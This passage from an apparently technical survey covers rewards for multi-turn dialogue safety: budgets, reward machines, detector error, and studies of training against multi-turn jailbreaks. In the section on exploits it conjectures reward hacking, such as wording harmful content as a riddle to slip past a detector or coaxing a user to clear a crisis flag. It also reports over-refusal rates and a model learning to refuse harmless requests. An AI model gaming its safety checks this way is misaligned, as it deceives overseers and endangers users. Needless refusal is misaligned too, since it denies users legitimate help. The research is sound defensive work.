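Sootla and colleagues define a reward that tests the balance before subtracting the current cost. At turn four the balance is still 0.1, so the reply earns its ordinary reward, and the penalty arrives only at turn five. The delay makes no difference in their theory, where tasks never end. But a user who has learned where the neighbour spends the evening may well leave before then, and the model would never receive the penalty. A developer should therefore test the balance after subtracting the cost.

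Discounting the cost creates another loophole. With γ_c = 0.9, the conversation above still fails because the discounted costs add up to about 1.02. If the user talks about the weather for two turns before asking about the gym, the total is only 0.98 and the conversation passes. Each harmless turn increases the remaining budget by about 11%, so a user who adds enough of them can get everything. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues don't discount the cost for their own method.

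The size of the penalty also matters. The proof uses an infinite penalty and shows that, if some policy has a finite expected result, the best policy has zero probability of exceeding the safety budget and is the most useful policy that meets this standard. An ordinary language model can't have a finite expected result under this penalty, because it always has some chance of exceeding the budget. Training therefore uses a finite penalty, n, which only approximates the guarantee. On one simulated task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably because they made learning unstable.

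#### How well does it work?

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks. They used three standard algorithms to train policies to swing up a pendulum while avoiding certain angles, training five policies per algorithm and testing each policy 100 times. No run exceeded the budget when the algorithms used the balance, but some runs did with methods that limited the average cost. The paper describes this as safety with probability 1, but 500 independent runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%. On harder navigation tasks, a few runs did go over budget.

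In a double-pendulum task, methods that limited average cost favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. A dialogue model trained with such a limit might similarly be very cautious with most users and reckless with a few.

When the policy in the double-pendulum task couldn't take its remaining safety budget into account, it left much of the budget unused and performed worse. This suggests that a dialogue model should also have the remaining budget in its prompt, so that it doesn't have to be equally cautious at every turn. A policy trained with a budget of 60 also worked with budgets of 40 and 80, and training with random budgets from 5 to 100 made it more reliable. A developer could perhaps train one dialogue model this way and give it a smaller budget for younger users.

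The method doesn't prevent violations during training, which matters less with simulated users than with real ones. Once the balance becomes negative, every later reply receives the same penalty, so the reward no longer favors good behavior over bad.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace this sudden penalty with a gradual one. Their state contains the total overspend so far, z, and the reward at each turn is

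r + Φ(z) − Φ(z_next)

Φ is zero when there is no overspend. As the overspend grows, Φ rises slowly at first and then linearly, so no single turn can have an enormous penalty. Suppose the allowance is 0.25 per turn, and the linear part starts at an overspend of 0.1 and has a slope of 10. For the four costs in the example, the overspend is 0.05, 0, 0.15 and 0.20, and the reward changes by −0.125, +0.125, −1.0 and −0.5. The intermediate terms cancel when these changes are added, so the total of −1.5 depends only on the final overspend.

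The second turn offsets the penalty for the first, so turns that use little of the safety budget can make up for turns that use a lot. This suits a limit on the long-run average, which is what Yu and colleagues study, but not a limit that a conversation must never exceed. They also explain why a running total can be easier to learn from than a changing λ. Every change to λ changes the reward and therefore the estimated value of every state, whereas their reward function stays fixed. For tasks with finitely many states, they prove that the total excess over the budget after T turns grows at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the average excess per turn shrinks towards zero.

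### A budget within one reply

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the safety budget to language models. Each step in its decision process is one token (a word or part of a word). The state consists of the prompt, the tokens written so far and the remaining budget, which starts at 10 for each reply.

InferenceGuard steers the model's output without changing its weights. It samples several possible continuations, each a block of tokens. A small network uses the language model's internal state and the remaining safety budget to predict whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. InferenceGuard heavily penalises continuations predicted to exceed the budget, keeps the most promising ones, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If it finds no safe continuation, it samples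 again, avoiding the tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions.

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for their problem is safe with probability 1 if one with a finite cost exists. Their practical system, InferenceGuard, only approximates the optimal policy. It kept 91.04% of replies within budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been safety-trained.

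They also compared it with search methods that subtract a multiple of the cost from the score. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but all produced replies that exceeded the budget, and they were overcautious with replies that were already safe. A fixed multiplier causes both problems because it penalises a cost of 1 equally whether the remaining budget is 9 or 0.5.

The three language-model systems apply their limits to different things:

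| System | What the limit covers | Promise | Trains or steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The tokens of one reply | Every reply stays within budget | Steers the writing of the reply |
| Chittepu and colleagues | One complete reply | Average cost stays below the limit | Steers the choice of reply |
| Gao and colleagues | The turns of a conversation | Average cost stays below the limit | Trains the model |

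None of them gives each conversation a budget that runs down over its turns, which the neighbour example needs. InferenceGuard could be extended to start each reply with the budget left from the previous one. But its network looks ahead only to the end of the current reply, so the system might use the whole budget on the first question and have to refuse reasonable requests later. Planning across turns would require a network trained on whole conversations.

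### Combining objectives with different time preferences

Keeping helpfulness and harm separate also lets a developer discount them at different rates, which is harder to do when both are combined in one reward. A developer might discount helpfulness, because users prefer quick answers, but not harm, because a leaked address is as dangerous at turn 40 as at turn 1.

*Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba) shows that a rational agent with several objectives must allow for rewards that aren't Markov. Rational here means that the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that it is indifferent between two options that are equally good for every objective, and that its preferences are dynamically consistent, so a plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reconsiders it later. *Consistent Aggregation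 of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) traces this requirement to objectives with different discount factors.

For example, suppose an exchange has a helpfulness of 1, discounted at 0.9 per turn, and a harm of 0.5, which isn't discounted. Counting turns from 0, its value at the start of the conversation is 0.9ᵗ − 0.5 if it takes place at turn t:

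| Turn | Discounted helpfulness | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.5 | +0.500 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.5 | +0.031 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.5 | −0.022 |

The exchange is worth having at turn 6 but not at turn 7. A reward that depends only on the current turn assigns the exchange the same value at both turns, and discounting can shrink that value but can't change its sign.

The developer could count time from the current turn, which would make the exchange worth +0.5 whenever it came up. But the model would then abandon its plan to decline at turn 7. Pitis and colleagues link this kind of inconsistency to human procrastination, in which people plan to do something later and change their minds when the time comes.

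To follow the original plan, the reward needs to depend on the turn number. With an overall discount factor of 0.9, the right reward for this exchange is

1 − 0.5/0.9ᵗ

which is about +0.06 at turn 6 and −0.05 at turn 7. This reward is Markov if the state includes the turn number, as the whole transcript does. But the weight on harm keeps growing. By turn 50, the model should refuse an equally helpful exchange if its harm is more than about 0.005. Few developers would want a model to become that cautious just because a conversation is long.

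A Lagrange multiplier doesn't avoid this problem, because J_R − λJ_C combines the two discounted sums in the same way. A strict safety budget does avoid it, because it limits harm directly, so the model never has to weigh harm against discounted helpfulness. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a budget needs only the original state and the remaining budget.

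## What if the facts that the reward tracks are wrong or hidden?

A reward machine gives the right reward only if it receives the right facts. In a dialogue, those facts come from a classifier or a language-model judge, which will sometimes be wrong about whether a reply supplies part A or whether a user is in crisis. If the reward depends only on the current turn, an error affects only that turn's reward, but a reward machine can carry the error in its state until the conversation ends.

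Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a crisis in 1% of harmless turns, independently each time, and the crisis flag stays set once raised. The chance that a harmless conversation of n turns ends with the flag set is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% after 10 turns, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. Over a whole 50-turn conversation, the reward applies the crisis rules to about 22% of turns on average, compared with 1% if it had no memory. To reduce the 39% to 1%, the classifier could raise a false alarm in only one turn in 5,000.

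Real errors are rarely independent. If the classifier raised a false alarm on every message from 1% of users and on no others, only 1% of conversations would end with the flag set. If no conversation had more than one false alarm, 50% would. The same per-turn error rate can produce either result, so developers have to measure errors over whole conversations.

A missed trigger is just as persistent. If the classifier misses 10% of crisis disclosures, a user who mentions suicide once at turn three and then asks about homework has a 10% chance of getting no protection for the remaining 47 turns.

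Letting the flag clear more easily reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose the classifier also reports "resolved" by mistake in 10% of turns. In long harmless conversations, the flag would then be wrongly set only about 9% of the time. But after a real disclosure, it would have only about a 35% chance of staying set through the next ten turns.

Errors can even reverse which reply earns more. In the four-state machine for parts A and B, supplying B earns +1 if nothing is out and −3 if A is out, while declining earns 0. Let q be the probability that the machine is in "A out" by mistake. For a user who never received A, supplying B then earns on average

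(1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q

Refusing earns more if q is above 25%. If 1% of turns produce a false report of part A, q passes 25% after 29 turns, so a model that can't read the machine's state would learn to refuse harmless requests for B late in long conversations. A penalty of 1,000 instead of 3 would lower the threshold to about 0.1%, which q would exceed after a single turn.

### How accurately can a program read a conversation?

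*SpecGuard*, the detector with 15 tracked facts, reads them with fixed text patterns instead of a trained classifier. It works in four steps:

1. A set of 52 matchers searches the messages and replies for evidence, such as terms from a dangerous field, procedural steps, or specific quantities and code. Each match keeps the text that triggered it.
2. Six more matchers work out what the user is requesting. A request to continue counts as harmful only if an earlier turn established a goal in the same risk category and that goal is still active.
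3. Fixed conditions determine which facts are true. For example, a reply counts as detailed help only if it combines subject matter, procedure and specifics, and doesn't effectively refuse.
4. Ten LTLf formulas, compiled into automata with two or three states, check the facts for forbidden patterns.

Four of the formulas concern a single turn and six concern two consecutive turns. A three-state automaton changes state when a harmful goal appears, keeps that state for one turn, and raises an alarm if the next turn completes the pattern. If the user talks about something unrelated in between, such as recipes, the automaton returns to its starting state. The earlier goal can then count only through the facts that describe the history.

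| Benchmark | Conversations | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData, English | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

SafeMTData counts every attack as a violation, even if the final reply is a refusal. None of four existing safety classifiers detected more than 63% of the violations in any of these benchmarks. However, each classifier judged one turn at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with the whole transcript.

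The formulas about consecutive turns added 172 correct detections and 14 false alarms on the English SafeDialBench, which has 2,005 violations. The single-turn formulas had already found most of the rest. This fits the earlier observation that many multi-turn failures end in a reply that is harmful by itself.

These error rates would be a problem in a real service. More than half of the conversations in each benchmark count as violations, but if only one in 1,000 real conversations did, the English SafeDialBench rates would produce about 110 false alarms for every violation caught. The English conversations also average only about five turns. If false alarms arose independently at a constant rate per turn, the 10.7% false-alarm rate over five turns would rise to about 68% over fifty. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the detector's overall score did not fall in conversations of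 five or more turns.

*SpecGuard* proves that each automaton raises an alarm exactly when its formula is true of the extracted facts. The proof doesn't cover extracting those facts from the text, where most of the difficulty lies. Any system that checks formulas against conversations has the same limitation, including TemporalGuard, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as using a backward-looking temporal logic to enforce constraints on a conversation up to the current turn.

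Facts about actions are easier to track than facts about prose. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its system, Agent-C, achieved 100% compliance with temporal rules on several benchmarks for language-model agents. An agent's call to a refund tool appears in a log with a name and an amount, so a program can check "never refund before verifying the customer" without interpreting any text. "Never reassure a user before asking about self-harm" has the same logical form, but checking it requires a judge to interpret what was said.

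### Facts that the conversation doesn't contain

Even a perfect reader of the text couldn't know a user's age or intentions, or whether they got part A from another source. A message such as "I'm 25" is evidence of age but doesn't prove it. A developer can sometimes replace the hidden fact with a visible one, as in "if the user says they are under 18, follow the rules for minors". A reward function can check whether the model follows that rule, but the rule doesn't protect a child who doesn't mention their age.

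The usual model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state is hidden, and the decision-maker receives observations whose probabilities depend on that state. In a dialogue, the user's intent is part of the hidden state and their messages are observations. The whole transcript is still a valid state, but it doesn't reveal the user's intent.

What the transcript can support is a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. Suppose 2% of the users who ask for part B already have part A from elsewhere and plan to combine them, and that these users are ten times as likely as others to ask how to store B. After that question, the odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, so the probability of a dangerous user is about 17%. If supplying B is worth +1 for a harmless user and −3 for a dangerous one, its expected value is

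0.83 × 1 − 0.17 × 3 = 0.32

This is higher than the 0 for declining, so the reward favours supplying B.

If the beliefs are correct, this reward gives every policy the same average return as a reward computed from the user's actual state of mind. This is because the belief gives the right average over all the users who could have produced a given transcript, and J is an average over transcripts. The reward therefore ranks policies correctly by average harm and helpfulness.

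But it can't guarantee that any particular conversation is safe. In the example, 17% of the users who receive B are dangerous. A rule against ever supplying B to a dangerous user would require the model to refuse whenever the probability that the user is dangerous is above zero, which in practice means always.

The guarantee about averages also fails if the developer turns beliefs back into yes-or-no facts. With a 50% cutoff, a user with a 40% chance of being dangerous counts as harmless. Supplying B then earns +1, although its expected value is −0.6.

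Beliefs also depend on the mix of users. If half of the simulated users in training are hostile, a classifier fitted to them will greatly overestimate how likely members of the public are to be hostile.

### Five weak signs of the same thing

A machine with uncertain inputs needs a belief about its own state, such as "A is out with a probability of 30%". Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways for an agent to estimate this state:

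- **Naive:** accept each yes-or-no reading and run the machine as usual.
- **Independent updating:** keep a probability for each machine state and treat every reading as fresh evidence.
- **Temporal dependency modelling:** train a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history.

Independent updating can go badly wrong, even though it looks like the careful option. In one of the paper's examples, a mining robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a square contains gold. After it digs there twice, independent updating gives a 51% chance that it has found gold, and after k times it gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true chance stays at 30%, because the square either contains gold or doesn't. Similarly, if a user repeats an ambiguous sentence five times and a classifier gives each one a 30% chance of indicating a crisis, independent updating gives 83%. Repetition may be a sign of distress,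 but this calculation wrongly treats the five messages as separate pieces of evidence.

Li and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments. With independent updating, the mining robot dug repeatedly in the same square to raise its belief. A cleaning robot often stayed in the hall without entering the kitchen, because it grew more confident that the chores were already done. With the naive method, a driving agent with a forward-facing camera often reversed through red lights. Temporal dependency modelling worked well in all four environments, with results close to those of an agent that had the true facts.

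Its drawback is that every machine needs its own model, trained on histories labelled with the correct machine state. For parts A and B, a developer would have to train a judge on whole conversations, instead of asking a general judge about one reply at a time and letting the machine keep track of earlier turns. The transitions that matter most for safety are also often the rarest, so the model would have few examples of them to learn from.

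General models may be good enough for the simpler methods. In the driving environment, GPT-4o identified facts from images nearly as well as a model trained for the purpose.

In all these experiments, the agents received correct rewards during training, and errors affected only their beliefs about the machine state. If a developer calculates a dialogue model's reward from a classifier's output, the classifier's errors affect the reward too.

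### Forecasting failure from an unfinished conversation

A belief can also be about the future. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) train a system called RECAST on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. After each turn, RECAST uses recent changes in the conversation and relevant earlier turns to estimate the probability that the first unsafe turn will come in one, two or three turns, or later. It issues a warning if the total probability for the next three turns exceeds a threshold.

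RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns before they happened, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also cut the share of failures with a warning from 91.8% to 85.7% and the average notice from 3.32 turns to 2.07. Performance varied by subject. RECAST warned of only 77.1% of failures involving chemical and biological harm, and it raised false alarms in 24.6% of harmless conversations about privacy.

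False alarms rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, although Lin and colleagues also attribute it to the greater complexity of long conversations.

Forecasts can't use information that hasn't appeared in the conversation yet. In one pair of examples, a harmful and a harmless conversation both start with four turns about how to prevent car theft, and RECAST gives both a risk of at most 0.11. At turn five, the harmful one moves on to vulnerabilities and its risk rises to 0.85.

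Lin and colleagues use the forecasts for warnings, but a developer could also use them in a reward. Subtracting the predicted risk at every turn would penalise harmless conversations that happen to look risky. Using the forecast for reward shaping would be safer, with Φ equal to minus the predicted risk during the conversation and 0 at the end. A mistaken forecast may then slow training but can't change how the reward ranks policies.

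### Noisy rewards and learned machines

Random noise in the reward is less serious than errors in the facts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, each transition gives a random reward drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the varying market price of a miner's gold. If the facts are exact, two reward machines have the same optimal policy when their average rewards match after every sequence of facts. A judge can therefore score the same violation anywhere between −4 and −2 without changing the optimal policy, as long as the average is right.

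Noise causes more trouble when an algorithm has to learn the machine from experience. Methods designed for exact rewards may find no machine that fits, or produce an enormous one that fits the noise. The paper's own algorithm requires a known limit on the noise, and large noise can still hide a real difference. For example, the algorithm can't distinguish rewards spread between 0 and 1 from rewards spread between 0.1 and 0.2, even though their averages differ.

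*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced Prob-IRM to handle errors in the facts, because real detectors, such as robot sensors, are rarely perfect. The method searches for the reward machine that best explains the histories with the least uncertainty. Parac (2026) reports in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that it performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines, and better than recurrent neural networks, which store the history in a learned memory.

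In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) go further and learn both the fact detector and the machine from rewards alone, using probabilities in place of definite facts and states. Their method generally beat recurrent networks in simulated navigation tasks, although they told it how many distinct facts to look for. It is less useful for writing a safety reward because it needs to learn from correct rewards, which a developer who can't reliably detect part A doesn't have.

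### What could a model learn to exploit?

Random errors tend to average out over training, but errors that depend on wording don't. Suppose a developer gives +1 for every answered request and −3 for every detected violation, so refusing earns 0. If the detector catches 98% of ordinary replies that supply B after A, these replies earn 1 − 2.94 = −1.94 on average. If it misses 80% of replies that present B as a riddle, those earn 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 on average, which is better than refusing. Once the model has produced a few riddles by chance, training will make them more common.

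The detector's average accuracy does not reflect this, because it was measured on replies that nobody had optimised against the detector. Fixed patterns may be especially easy to avoid. *SpecGuard* acknowledges that its published rules could help attackers evade it, and a model might find the same gaps by trial and error without reading the rules.

Memory could create more loopholes. A model could ask a user in crisis "Are you feeling better now?" and get a polite "yes" that clears the flag. It could spread part A over three replies, each too vague to count. It could also earn the +1 for supplying a part by writing text that only resembles that part.

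These examples are conjectures about dialogue models. The closest demonstrated behaviour is the robot that kept digging in the same square. Its mistaken belief brought it no reward, because the reward depended on the true facts. If the reward had depended on the belief, the robot would have been rewarded for digging there.

No algorithm can correct for every error of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* cites an earlier proof that learning is impossible if rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily. A developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the tracker, such as human labels for a random sample of the conversations that the model produces during training. The developer has to keep taking new samples, because a detector that was accurate on the model's early replies may be much less accurate on the replies that training has since selected.

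## What has training on multi-turn rewards achieved?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually ask raters to compare two replies to the same message. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead used only feedback on which of two complete conversations was better. In their method, the state at each turn is the whole transcript so far.

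They argue that comparing single turns is short-sighted, because the quality of a reply can depend on what happens later. For example, a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well can answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater who sees only that turn may prefer the direct answer, because the benefit of asking appears only after the user replies and the chatbot uses the new information.

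Showing the rater all the earlier turns doesn't solve this problem, since the turns that matter haven't happened yet. Either the rater has to wait until the conversation ends, or the training algorithm has to give the earlier reply credit for later rewards.

Their main algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), trains a model against itself to find a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. This goal doesn't require a score for each conversation, so it still makes sense when preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three annotators who ranked ways of helping a distressed user. If MTPO didn't also keep the model close to its original version, the solution in that example would be to choose each of the three responses a third of the time. Any other policy would then win exactly half of its comparisons against this one, but few developers would want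 to choose a response to a distressed user at random.

Shani and colleagues tested the approach by training T5, an older language model, in two simulated settings, neither of which tests safety. In one, the model plays a teacher who guides a student through a random topic, and the feedback follows a written description of effective learning. Multi-turn methods clearly outperformed single-turn ones, and learning directly from preferences worked better than first fitting a reward to them. In the other, the model plays a car dealer who wants a high sale price. There, learning from preferences between conversations worked about as well as using the price as the reward.

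### Combining the scores of several turns

In two safety studies from 2026, a judge scores every reply in the context of the conversation, and a formula combines the scores into one reward.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, trained two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The models first learned from about 500 examples, most of them refusals with an explanation. Reinforcement learning on 7,000 simulated dialogues followed. A larger model, InternVL3-78B, reads the full dialogue and scores each turn for helpfulness and safety. The reward for a conversation is

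r = Σ αₜ(0.1 × helpfulnessₜ + safetyₜ)

The weights αₜ add up to 1 and depend on how consistently the model behaves. For each prompt, the training program samples eight attempts and calculates

Uₜ = (variance of the safety scores at turn t) × e^(−their mean)

Each weight is proportional to e^(Uₜ), so a turn counts for more if the model is safe in some attempts and unsafe in others. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and four of the eight replies at turn three score 0 and four score 1. The variance is 0.25 and the mean is 0.5, so U is about 0.15. That turn gets about 16% more weight than one where all eight replies score the same. A wider scoring scale can produce larger differences.

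Zhu and colleagues write that the exponential factor also deals with turns where the model is consistently unsafe. But if all eight replies get the same low score, the variance is zero and so is U. A larger weight wouldn't help anyway, because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes replies more likely if they score above their group's average, and a safety score that all eight share doesn't affect which replies are above average.

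The table compares three ways of combining the turns for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An attack succeeds if the reply is unsafe. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original, ignoring ties.

| How the reward combines turns | Successful attacks | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Equal weights | 29.5% | 27.4% | 53.5% |
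| Lowest safety score | 10.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Weights based on variance | 28.1% | 63.2% | 58.2% |

The lowest-score rule did best by a wide margin when the requirement was never to give a harmful reply. This makes sense because good replies can offset a bad one in a weighted sum but can't raise the minimum. Zhu and colleagues prefer their own weights because those weights balanced safety and helpfulness better. Of four existing training methods, SPA-VL came closest on attacks, at 30.9%, but it won only 33.5% of the helpfulness comparisons.

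Another result makes these differences harder to trust. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 1 reduced the helpfulness win rate from 63.2% to 26.7%, while training on helpfulness alone gave 48.0%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to too much weight on helpfulness disrupting the habit of refusing and then explaining, but large random differences between training runs could produce the same pattern.

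The method did not make LLaVA-NeXT refuse more harmless requests. On the OR-Bench test, its refusal rate fell from 8.5% before training to 7.5% afterwards, compared with 17.5% for SPA-VL. On PHTest, it fell from 17.0% to 12.8%, compared with 27.0% for SPA-VL.

#### Putting the worst turn into the reward

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, combine the average with the minimum. Their judge reads the history and scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and the program turns these scores into a single number between 0 and 1. The reward for a conversation is

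R = λ × (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) × (average turn score)

If λ is 0.5, a ten-turn conversation with nine perfect replies and one that scores 0 has an average of 0.9 but a reward of 0.45. A conversation in which every reply scores 0.8 has a reward of 0.8. The average alone would rank the first conversation higher. It would also penalize a single bad reply less in a longer conversation, since one score of 0 among otherwise perfect replies lowers the average by 0.1 over ten turns but only 0.02 over fifty.

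The judge also writes the next user message, so the attack adapts to the model's latest reply. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, first on 12,934 example dialogues and then by reinforcement learning on 2,000 more. They tested the models on 3,227 conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation passes the safety test if its replies average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

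| Training | Conversations that pass on safety |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Single-turn examples | 21.8% |
| Single-turn examples, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn examples | 41.6% |
| Multi-turn examples, then reinforcement learning | 55.5% |
| The same without the combined reward | 51.1% |
| The same without adaptive attacks | 51.1% |

The combined reward contributes about 4 of the 43 points of total improvement. Multi-turn examples alone account for 29, so most of the gain comes before any multi-turn reward is used. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 24.7% to 64.9%.

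Models trained by existing single-turn methods seem much less safe in conversations, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. One 3-billion-parameter model, trained with a method called TIS, passed 73.2% of single-turn tests but only 26.9% of conversations, which Hu and colleagues treat as a failure to generalise. A six-turn conversation needs an average score of at least 2.8 to pass, so its replies can lose only one point in total. If every reply independently had a 73% chance of full marks, between 15% and 49% of conversations would pass, depending on how many points the other replies lost. The observed rate is within that range, so this comparison doesn't establish that the earlier turns made the model less safe.

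### When in a conversation does safety fail?

Hu and colleagues also recorded the first turn at which each conversation failed and used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, to calculate the share of conversations that get through a given turn without failing. For each turn, the method calculates the failure rate among conversations that are still running and have not yet failed. If 10% fail at turn one and 20% of the rest fail at turn two, the share that get through both turns is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A conversation that ends without a failure counts only up to its last turn.

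| Result | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe reply | 82.1% | 32.2% | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| Unsafe final reply | 55.7% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 3.4% |
| Survival through turn eight | 6.0% | 67.7% | 12.9% | 71.2% |

After training, about nine in ten conversations that contained an unsafe reply still ended with a safe one, so a reward based only on the final reply would miss most of the remaining failures.

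For the smaller model, the survival figures correspond to a constant failure risk of about 30% per turn before training and 5% afterwards. If the risk stayed at 5%, about 8% of fifty-turn conversations would have no failure. On SafeMT, a separate benchmark, the benefit also shrank as conversations got longer. Training reduced the attack success rate from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn dialogues, but only from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn ones.

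The survival analysis counts any score below 2 as a failure, including a bare refusal (0) and a plain "no" without an alternative (1). By that definition, survival through ten turns improves from 4% to 71%. Only negative scores mean that the reply contained something risky, and if only those count as failures, survival improves from 9% to 80%. The large improvement therefore doesn't come only from politer refusals.

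The helpfulness scores are weak evidence about over-refusal because the test conversations come mainly from safety benchmarks and the scoring guide doesn't penalise correct refusals.

### Can single-turn data make conversations safer?

Hu and colleagues' ablation suggests that multi-turn data are important, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, got large improvements without any. Their method, Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure, trains on 400 harmful requests with no earlier turns, each paired with a safe reply to imitate and a bad reply to avoid.

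They tested five models against seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapt to the model's replies. An attack succeeds if any reply in the conversation is harmful. The table gives the average success rate over the seven attacks. "Best existing method" is whichever of the seven methods they compared had the lowest average for that model.

| Model | Best existing method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 53.1% | 26.6% |
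| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 54.7% | 34.4% |

In all 35 combinations of model and attack, attacks succeeded least often against models trained with TRACE. The strongest attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 54% of the time on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven existing methods left the model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than before training.

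Some of the comparison figures look like copying errors, which makes the size of the advantage less certain. The untrained Qwen-3.5-27B and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B have identical results on all seven attacks, to two decimal places. Three existing methods also have identical results on Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B for one of the attacks.

The safety gain also came with more over-refusal. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5.5%. A gentler setting reduced this to 12.2%, with an average attack success rate of 31.3%. W-DOOR, an existing method, refused about as many safe prompts (11.8%) but let 59.3% of attacks succeed.

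#### A conditional bound on accumulated risk

Li and colleagues begin their analysis with a negative result. Two models can have the same loss on single-turn preference data, while one gives T more unsafe replies than the other in a T-turn conversation. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the training examples to the conversations. With such an assumption, they prove that

expected number of unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))]B + L

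The terms are as follows:

- B is the original model's risk, calculated by adding up its probability of producing an unsafe token at each safety-critical point that conversations with the new model reach.
- ρ is the share of B at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent, where training has suppressed the unsafe tokens.
- Δ measures that suppression. Training has divided the probability of unsafe tokens in the matching example by at least e^Δ.
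- ε limits the mismatch between the example and the conversation. Moving from one to the other may increase the relevant probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε.
- L is the total increase in risk at all the other points.

If training divides the unsafe probability by 10, the mismatch factor is 1.1, ρ is 80% and L is zero, the bound is about 30% of B. If the mismatch factor is 4 instead, the bound is 148% of B, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. It can guarantee one only if the suppression factor (10 in this example) is larger than the square of the mismatch factor.

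The bound also applies to the chance of at least one unsafe reply, since that chance can't exceed the expected number of unsafe replies. But B adds up probabilities over many tokens and can easily be larger than 1. When it is, even 30% of B may be too high to usefully limit the failure rate. Li and colleagues also point out that B measures the original model on conversations with the new one. A bound below B therefore doesn't prove that the new model is safer than the original was in its own conversations.

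To meet the two-part requirement, the model would have to connect a request for B, made after it has supplied A, with a training example in which someone openly asks for the whole dangerous combination. The model might make that connection, but the training objective can't teach it directly because it never compares a request for B after A with the same request in a new conversation. The experiments show that training can prevent much of the harm in current multi-turn attacks without that comparison, probably because the attacks usually end in a reply that is harmful by itself.

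### Knowing an instruction and obeying it

Some requirements depend on earlier turns. A user may ask for a summary in bullet points, set a limit of 100 words, and then drop the bullets. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trained two models to follow such changing instructions. The instructions concern only formatting, but they have the same logical form as a user's request never to mention calories. Scripts generate the users' changes, so a program can always determine which instructions are still in force. It can also check every reply exactly, which avoids the classifier errors that would affect most safety rewards.

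The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to write a record of current and withdrawn instructions before it replies.
2. It trains on its own outputs, but only those with a perfect record and a reply that passes every check.
3. It learns from 931 pairs of replies to the same conversation. In about 70% of them, the rejected reply follows a withdrawn instruction, and in the rest it breaks a current one.

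The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 300 conversations that include types of instruction absent from training.

| Training | Obeys current instructions | Follows withdrawn instructions | Whole conversation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| Plus pairs about current instructions only | 88.1% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Plus pairs about withdrawn instructions only | 82.7% | 14.2% | 34.3% |
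| Plus both kinds of pair | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
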